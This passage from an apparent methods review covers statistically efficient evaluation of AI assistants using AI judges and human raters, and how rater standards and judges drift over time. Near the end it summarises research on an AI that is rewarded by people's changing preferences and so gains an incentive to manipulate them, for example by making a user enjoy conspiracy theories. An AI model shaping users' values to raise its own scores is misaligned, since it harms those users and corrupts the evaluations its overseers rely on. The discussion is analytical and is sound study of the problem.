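The theorem covers only unbiased methods, so another option is to accept a little bias in return for less random error. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate how often the judge catches real failures and how often it raises false alarms, and keep both rates within limits based on the human ratings. Their best version had up to about 30 percent less squared error than the strongest alternative, mostly when there were few human ratings.

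### Grouping answers by the judge's score

A simpler method, stratified sampling, uses the judge's scores only to choose which answers people rate. Researchers group answers with similar scores and have people rate a random sample from each group, with larger samples from larger groups in proportion to their size. They then calculate the average rating for each group and average those results, weighting each group by its size.

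Suppose the judge gives high scores to 70 percent of the assistant's answers and low scores to the rest. Clinicians would pass 95 percent of the high-scoring answers and 45 percent of the low-scoring ones, or 80 percent overall. A simple random sample of 100 might contain 38 low-scoring answers instead of 30, which would make the assistant look worse than it is. Taking exactly 70 from one group and 30 from the other prevents this. The variance falls from 0.16 to

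0.7 × (0.95 × 0.05) + 0.3 × (0.45 × 0.55) = 0.1075

per rating, so 134 ratings are as good as 200 from a simple random sample.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared this method with more complicated ones on three datasets of human preferences between AI answers and on human checks of 19 question-answering systems. Since people had already rated everything, the researchers could hide the ratings, reveal only those a method selected, and measure how close its estimate came to the true average. They repeated this thousands of times, usually revealing up to a quarter of the ratings.

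Most of the benefit came from grouping by score. Without this grouping, the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true figure) was 7 to 62 percent higher on the preference data and almost three times as high for one of the question-answering systems.

Once the answers were in ten groups, the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1.00 to 5.27 percent. That reduction requires the ideal weights, which researchers could calculate only if people had rated everything. When Liu and colleagues estimated the weights from the sample instead, one standard method gave results between 2.5 percent better and 0.5 percent worse than grouping alone.

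Without groups, correction reduced the error on the preference data by up to 38 percent. It adds little to a grouped design because both methods use the judge's scores, and grouping has already removed most of the variation those scores could predict. For the same reason, Kim's formula should still be a reasonable guide to how many ratings a grouped design needs.

More groups aren't always better. In one preference dataset with four types of task, five groups per type worked better than ten when there were only 100 ratings. With ten groups per type, 30 of the 40 groups had just two ratings each.

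#### Uneven allocation

Proportional sampling assigns many ratings to answers about which there is little doubt. In the example above, clinicians pass nearly all of the high-scoring answers, so rating more of them adds little information. Splitting the ratings about equally between the two groups would reduce the number needed from 134 to about 114.

This requires knowing in advance where people's ratings will vary, and the judge's confidence is an unreliable guide. When Liu and colleagues used that confidence to allocate ratings, the error fell for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, but the change in error ranged from a 49.5 percent decrease to a 71.7 percent increase. For the system with the worst result, the judge had given almost perfect scores to the top group, so the method cut that group's ratings from 25 to 5, even though people rejected 23 percent of its answers.

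Kim calculates smaller gains from collecting fewer human ratings on topics where the judge predicts them well. With 500 answers on a topic where *R*² is 0.8 and 500 where it is 0.3, the best split needs 94 human ratings, while an even split needs about 101. The largest saving in Kim's examples is 12.9 percent, but a badly chosen split can double the number of ratings needed. An even split is therefore a sensible default unless the maker has good evidence from earlier ratings.

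### When a 95 percent interval isn't one

A 95 percent interval should contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. If the maker has promised, for example, that at least 75 percent of answers meet the clinicians' standard, an interval that is too narrow could make a failing assistant appear to pass.

Liu and colleagues found that some methods gave accurate estimates but unreliable intervals. In one method, a fifth of the ratings were collected as a pilot, and the results helped determine where to collect the rest. This method had less error than allocation based on the judge's scores alone for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems. But its 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 88.09 to 93.54 percent of the time. When the allocation was based on the pilot alone, that rate fell to between 75 and 91 percent.

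The intervals were often too narrow because a few ratings are not enough to measure how much ratings vary. For example, if all three ratings from a group happen to be passes, the group seems to have no variation.

The estimates were also biased. If a group's pilot ratings all happen to be passes, the method assigns it few further ratings, so those lucky passes make up most of its average. A group with mixed pilot ratings gets many more, which dilute any bad luck in the pilot, so good and bad luck don't cancel out.

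Deciding how many ratings to collect from each group before seeing any avoids this bias, but intervals can still be too narrow when groups are very small. With 100 ratings, the intervals for one system contained the true value only 85.5 percent of the time, even without a pilot.

Checking the results every day and stopping when they look good causes a similar problem, because each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. The anytime-valid method above produces intervals that remain correct whenever the maker stops. A maker that uses ordinary intervals should fix the number of ratings in advance.

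### Choosing between versions

Comparing two versions of an assistant takes more ratings than measuring one, because both results are uncertain. If each version passes about 80 percent of the time and has an effective sample size of 200, the difference between them has a margin of error of 7.8 points. Reducing this to 3 points would take about 1,370 ratings per version.

Testing both versions on the same questions helps. If the sample happens to contain unusually hard questions, both scores fall and the difference between them changes little. The variance of the difference is

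Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*),

where the covariance measures how far the errors in the two estimates move together. If the ratings of the two versions have a correlation of 0.5, the maker needs about 680 ratings per version instead of 1,370.

A method that measures each system more accurately can still be worse at finding the best one. In Liu and colleagues' study, allocating ratings unevenly based on the judge's confidence gave more accurate scores for most of the 19 systems. But with 100 ratings per system, it picked the wrong winner 14.2 percent of the time, compared with 10.1 percent for proportional sampling. With 350, both methods were wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

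Dorner and colleagues show that an uncorrected judge can exactly reverse the ranking of systems that are better than it is. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. System A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and system B gets the same 80 right plus 10 more. The judge marks every answer that differs from its own as wrong, so it gives A 95 points and B 90, although B is better.

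Even large public rankings can be uncertain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looks at the mathematics leaderboard of Arena, a website where people compare AI models' answers. In October 2026, the data were compatible with the top-listed model having any true rank from 1 to 29.

Sargent and colleagues combine human comparisons with an AI judge's predictions, and correct for how websites where people compare models show some pairs more often than others. In experiments with artificial data, this cut costs by up to 53 percent without losing precision. They also prove that as long as the judge is imperfect, the website has to keep choosing some human comparisons at random. If it stopped comparing a pair of models, it couldn't detect the judge's mistakes about that pair.

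### What the panel would have said

All of these methods estimate the result the panel would have given if it had rated every answer. If the panel is biased, the estimate has the same bias. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study, for example, missed most factual errors in assertively written texts. If an AI judge had found those errors, correcting its scores with the crowdworkers' ratings would have made a good estimate inaccurate, even though the margin of error was narrow.

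Kim acknowledges that the formula treats human ratings as the gold standard and doesn't account for unreliable raters. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed on principle, so each would have produced a different "correct" average.

If an evaluation needs fewer ratings, its maker can improve them by giving raters more time for each one. A doctor who spends five minutes on each of 200 answers works for nearly 17 hours. In the same time, the doctor could spend 15 minutes on each of 65 answers, which is enough to look up the doses and read the guidelines.

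### A practical order of steps

The maker of the health assistant could plan its evaluation like this:

1. Write down the claim and choose the panel. For "at least 75 percent of answers meet clinical guidelines", the panel should be clinicians.
2. Decide how precise the result has to be, and calculate how many ratings that would take if people did all the work. Do this separately for each group of users that needs its own result.
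3. Estimate *R*² from earlier ratings of a similar version, or from a pilot of at least 50 random answers. If it is below about 0.4, consider using human ratings alone.
4. Put a cautious value into Kim's formula. If the pilot suggests 0.7, planning with 0.5 means that an effective sample size of 200 takes about 111 human ratings when the judge scores 1,000 answers. Compare the cost of several combinations before choosing one.
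5. Have the AI judge score all 1,000 answers, and sort them by score into ten groups of 100. Draw 12 at random from each group, which makes 120 in total and leaves a small margin.
6. Have the clinicians rate the 120 answers without seeing the judge's scores.
7. Average the ratings in each group, weight each average by the size of its group, and calculate the interval. If an older set of fully rated answers is available, repeat the whole procedure on it many times to check that 95 percent intervals contain the true value about 95 percent of the time.
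8. Collect new human ratings for each version under comparison. Landesberg and Narayan found that a correction based on one system worked for three others but failed badly for one designed to be unhelpful, and only a fresh sample of reference ratings revealed the failure.

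## How long does an evaluation stay valid as people and AI change?

New ratings can show whether an old result still holds for a new version of the assistant only if the raters still judge by the same standard. One-directional alignment treats that standard as fixed, but under the bidirectional framework people are expected to change too, partly because they use AI. After forty conversations with a health assistant, a patient may know better than a newcomer what a good answer looks like, or she may be so used to the assistant's omissions that she no longer notices them. Either way, a score she gives in June may mean something different from one she gave in January.

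### Criteria drift

People's standards for judging AI outputs can change within an hour. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine people who had built products with language models. Each had up to 40 minutes to set up automatic checks for 100 outputs from GPT-3.5. The model's task was to identify well-known people and things in tweets and describe them. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, which participants could edit, and asked them to mark some outputs as good or bad. It then chose the checks that agreed best with their marks.

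Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered some criteria only while grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most of the items were proper nouns.

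The added criteria are probably an improvement, because participants had learned something about the task. The proper-noun change is harder to assess, because the original rule may have been too strict or participants may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. A clinician might lower a standard in the same way, first requiring every reply about headaches to list all the symptoms that need urgent care, then settling for most of them after reading 50 replies that each omit one.

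Shankar and colleagues suspect that people never fully settle on their criteria, because new outputs keep raising new questions. One short session with nine people can't establish that, but even a temporary change in criteria can distort a comparison. If clinicians rate all of version A before version B, any change in their strictness will look like a difference between the versions. The maker can prevent this by mixing replies from both versions in random order. It can also have clinicians read about 20 replies before they agree on a rubric, as one participant recommended.

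### Revising the test and the prompt together

If people discover what they want by looking at outputs, a test that they write in advance will miss some of it. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built a tool for revising the test and the AI system's instructions at the same time:

1. A language model writes inputs that the current instructions may not handle well.
2. The user marks a response as wrong and explains why, choosing from suggested reasons or writing a new one.
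3. The tool generates three similar inputs, so that the user can see whether the reason applies beyond one case.
4. The tool proposes new instructions, which the user can edit or reject.
5. The tool runs the new instructions on every case collected so far. An AI judge marks the results, and the user can correct its marks.

Sixteen people wrote rules for moderating a campus forum and restaurant reviews, using this tool for one task and a plain editor for the other, with ten minutes for each. They collected an average of 14.2 test cases with the tool and 7.9 with the editor, and the share of cases that exposed a mistake was 52 percent with the tool and 27 percent with the editor. Nine participants put concrete examples in their instructions when using the tool, compared with two when using the editor.

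After each task, participants labelled 20 real posts or reviews as acceptable or problematic. An AI model following their instructions matched these labels better when they had used the tool, with an average F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.56 without it. But participants labelled the posts after working with the tool's suggestions, so some of the improvement could have come from participants moving towards the AI's idea of an acceptable post. Labels from before the session would have helped separate the two effects.

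A growing test set also makes scores from different months hard to compare. Suppose the health assistant passes 90 of 100 cases in January. By June the maker has added 50 difficult cases, and the assistant passes 30 of them. Its score falls from 90 to 80 percent, even if the assistant hasn't changed. The maker should keep reporting the score on the original 100 cases separately.

### Does using AI change people's standards?

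*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that working with a biased AI system increased people's own bias. Participants judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, first 150 times alone and then 300 times with the chance to change their answer after seeing the AI's. They changed 33 percent of their answers when the AI disagreed and 0.3 percent when it agreed.

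In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who reflected on policy questions with an AI guide shifted their views by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.24 points in a control group. The control group then shifted more during the group discussion, so the AI may have affected when people reconsidered their views more than whether they did.

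People may not notice when AI influences their judgments. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, annotators whose labels moved towards an AI model's suggestions mostly reported more confidence in their work than annotators without suggestions. Asking raters is therefore a poor way to find out whether their standards have changed.

The best evidence about standards for AI itself comes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. Visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1 percent, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both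 years.

New voters were harsher on their first recorded vote than earlier voters had been on theirs, but a change in who voted can't explain the whole increase. Among voters the researchers followed for at least a month, the same voter's rate of rejecting both answers rose by 1.90 points a month. Harder questions don't seem to explain it either. The increase was still 1.63 points a month after the researchers adjusted for the prompts' language and difficulty and for whether they involved code or maths, although they didn't have the prompts' text.

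People's choices between answers were much more stable. From January to August 2024, among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 percentage points. A ranking of two assistants may therefore stay valid longer than a claim that 80 percent of one assistant's answers are acceptable.

Exposure to better AI may explain the harsher votes. The average model on Arena in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 percent against the average model from May 2023. But model quality rose almost exactly in step with time, so Chen and colleagues can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over the same months. They also can't tell whether voters wanted more or noticed more mistakes. A voter who rejects more answers because she has learned to spot invented references has become a better rater.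 Practice may also have made the crowdworkers in Jain and colleagues' study better raters.

### How AI judges age

An AI judge can go out of date even when the correct answers stay the same. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to hard maths problems. Some judges learned from the answers of four weaker, mostly older models, and others from the answers of five stronger, mostly newer ones. The researchers used three base models and three training methods.

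| Comparison | Average difference in accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge on newer models' answers, compared with older models' answers | 4 points lower | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Retrained judge on newer models' answers, compared with the old judge | 4 points higher | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Retrained judge on older models' answers, compared with the old judge | 1 point lower | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| Any judge on new questions, compared with questions from its training | 5 points lower | −10.2 to +0.6 |

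The old judges lost accuracy at least partly because of their old training data, since retrained judges did better on the same answers. Stronger models may also make subtler mistakes. Unfamiliar questions reduced accuracy slightly more than unfamiliar models did. A health assistant's judge might therefore lose as much accuracy on the first questions about a new illness as on answers from a new version of the assistant.

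A developer may not have to train a new judge from scratch each time newer models appear. With one of the training methods, Singh and colleagues gave the old judges further training on the newer models' answers. For two of the three base models, this worked almost as well as training a new judge on those answers.

The study compared weaker models with stronger ones at a single point in time, so it doesn't show how many months a judge stays valid. Its judges were fairly small models with special training, and a large general model that follows a rubric could stay valid longer.

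In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), large commercial chatbots scored the same political actions repeatedly over several weeks, and their scores drifted. Waiting a month changed a judgement less than switching chatbots did. The chatbots could search the web, so their scores may have followed the news. An evaluation's maker can reduce this kind of drift by using a fixed version of a model without web access.

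### Has the assistant changed, or have the raters?

Suppose a panel rates 200 of the health assistant's answers in January and passes 80 percent of them. The AI judge also passes 80 percent. In June, the maker collects 200 new answers to similar questions. The judge still passes 80 percent, but the panel passes only 68 percent.

The assistant may have become worse without the judge detecting it, or the panel may have become stricter. To find out, the maker has the panel rate the January answers again, mixed with the June answers and with the dates removed.

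| Answers and when the panel rated them | If the assistant got worse | If the raters got stricter |
|---|---|---|
| January answers, in January | 80% pass | 80% pass |
| June answers, in June | 68% pass | 68% pass |
| January answers, again in June | 80% pass | 68% pass |

If the panel passes 80 percent of the January answers again, its standard hasn't changed. The assistant has become worse by 12 points, and the judge's scores don't show the decline. The maker should repair the assistant and update the judge with recent answers. If the panel now passes only 68 percent of the January answers, the assistant is about as good as before, and the judge's scores still reflect the January standard.

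The true explanation may be a mixture. If the panel passes 74 percent of the January answers in June, the raters account for half of the fall and the assistant for the other half:

80 − 68 = (80 − 74) + (74 − 68).

The fixed set has to be large enough to detect a change. Suppose 30 of the 200 January answers go from pass to fail and 6 go from fail to pass. The pass rate falls by 12 points, with a margin of error of about 6. With 50 saved answers and the same proportions, the margin would be about 11 points, almost as large as the fall.

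The maker should bring back the same raters if it can, because a new panel may have been stricter all along. It should also keep the saved answers out of the training data for the assistant and the judge, and set aside any answer whose facts have changed. If regulators halve a recommended dose in April, a clinician who fails the January answer in June is following new evidence and may not have changed her standard.

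Mixing old and new answers could make the old ones look worse by contrast. Chen and colleagues looked for a similar effect on Arena and found that voters who had just seen a stronger model were no harsher in their next vote.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether unchanged references can correct for rater drift, using 18 models that had never changed. On raw votes, 17 of them seemed to be getting worse, and "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month across all 18. For each model, the researchers then used only pairs without that model to estimate how much harsher voters had become. Subtracting this estimate left an average increase of 0.19 points a month. Saved answers should be an even stricter reference, because Arena's unchanged models still received new questions.

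### Old values or new ones?

A fixed set can show that the raters' standard has moved, but the maker still has to decide which standard the assistant should meet. Suppose one group of patients used to want antibiotics for colds, until the assistant explained that antibiotics don't work against viruses. Another group used to want a referral whenever there was doubt, but after months of soothing replies they prefer reassurance. Approval of the assistant's advice rises from 60 to 80 percent in both groups, but only the first group's change looks like progress.

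Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the choice mathematically. Let θₜ be a person's state of mind at time *t*, including her preferences and beliefs, and let *R* be the value she places on the AI's action *a*ₜ. An AI system could try to maximise either of these totals:

- Σ *R*(*a*ₜ; θₜ), which uses her view at each moment
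- Σ *R*(*a*ₜ; θ₀), which uses her original view throughout

In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into someone who enjoys them. He values the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. If each exposure is scored by his values at the time, the total after *n* exposures is −100 + 100(*n* − 1), which is positive once *n* is more than 2. An AI that maximizes this total therefore has an incentive to change Bob's values. This is a strong argument for keeping the old standard, because otherwise an assistant can raise its score by making people easier to please.

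The old standard has the opposite problem. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him even if he later loses interest. Using January's ratings would likewise judge the assistant by patients' earlier, mistaken belief about antibiotics. People also have a claim to have their current views used, because they live with the consequences of the assistant's advice.

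Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change. Each could encourage the AI to influence people in unwanted ways or make it so cautious that it would often do nothing. They still think acceptable compromises are possible, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change.

An evaluator could also look at how the change came about. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measures how people's attitudes change after a conversation with an AI model and compares this to the changes seen in earlier deliberative polls, in which people learn about and discuss a policy before giving their opinions. A change that resembles the result of informed discussion is easier to defend. However, a misleading argument can lead people to the same conclusion as a good one, and no such poll exists for most questions about a health assistant.

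The maker could run its own smaller test by randomly assigning patients to have access to the assistant or not. After six months, a clinician would explain the relevant facts to both groups and ask what they want. If the users still prefer advice against antibiotics, the maker has good reason to adopt the new standard. If their preference for reassurance disappears once they understand the risks, it should keep the old standard. In the meantime, it can report results by both standards, as Chen and colleagues recommend. Dose limits should follow medical evidence, whatever patients prefer.

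Researchers in the bidirectional programme recognise the problem but have no rule for resolving it. In their 2024 review, Shen and colleagues call for continuous updates to AI systems and continuous study of how AI influences people. In the plan for the CHI 2026 workshop, Shen and colleagues ask how alignment goals have changed as people and AI adapt to each other. Neither document specifies how often to repeat an evaluation, or whose values should count when AI has changed them.

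The review also suggests forecasting how human values will change, so that AI systems can adapt in advance. This could make the problem worse. For example, a developer might predict that patients will come to prefer reassurance and make its assistant more reassuring now. The assistant may then create that preference, which would make the forecast look correct.
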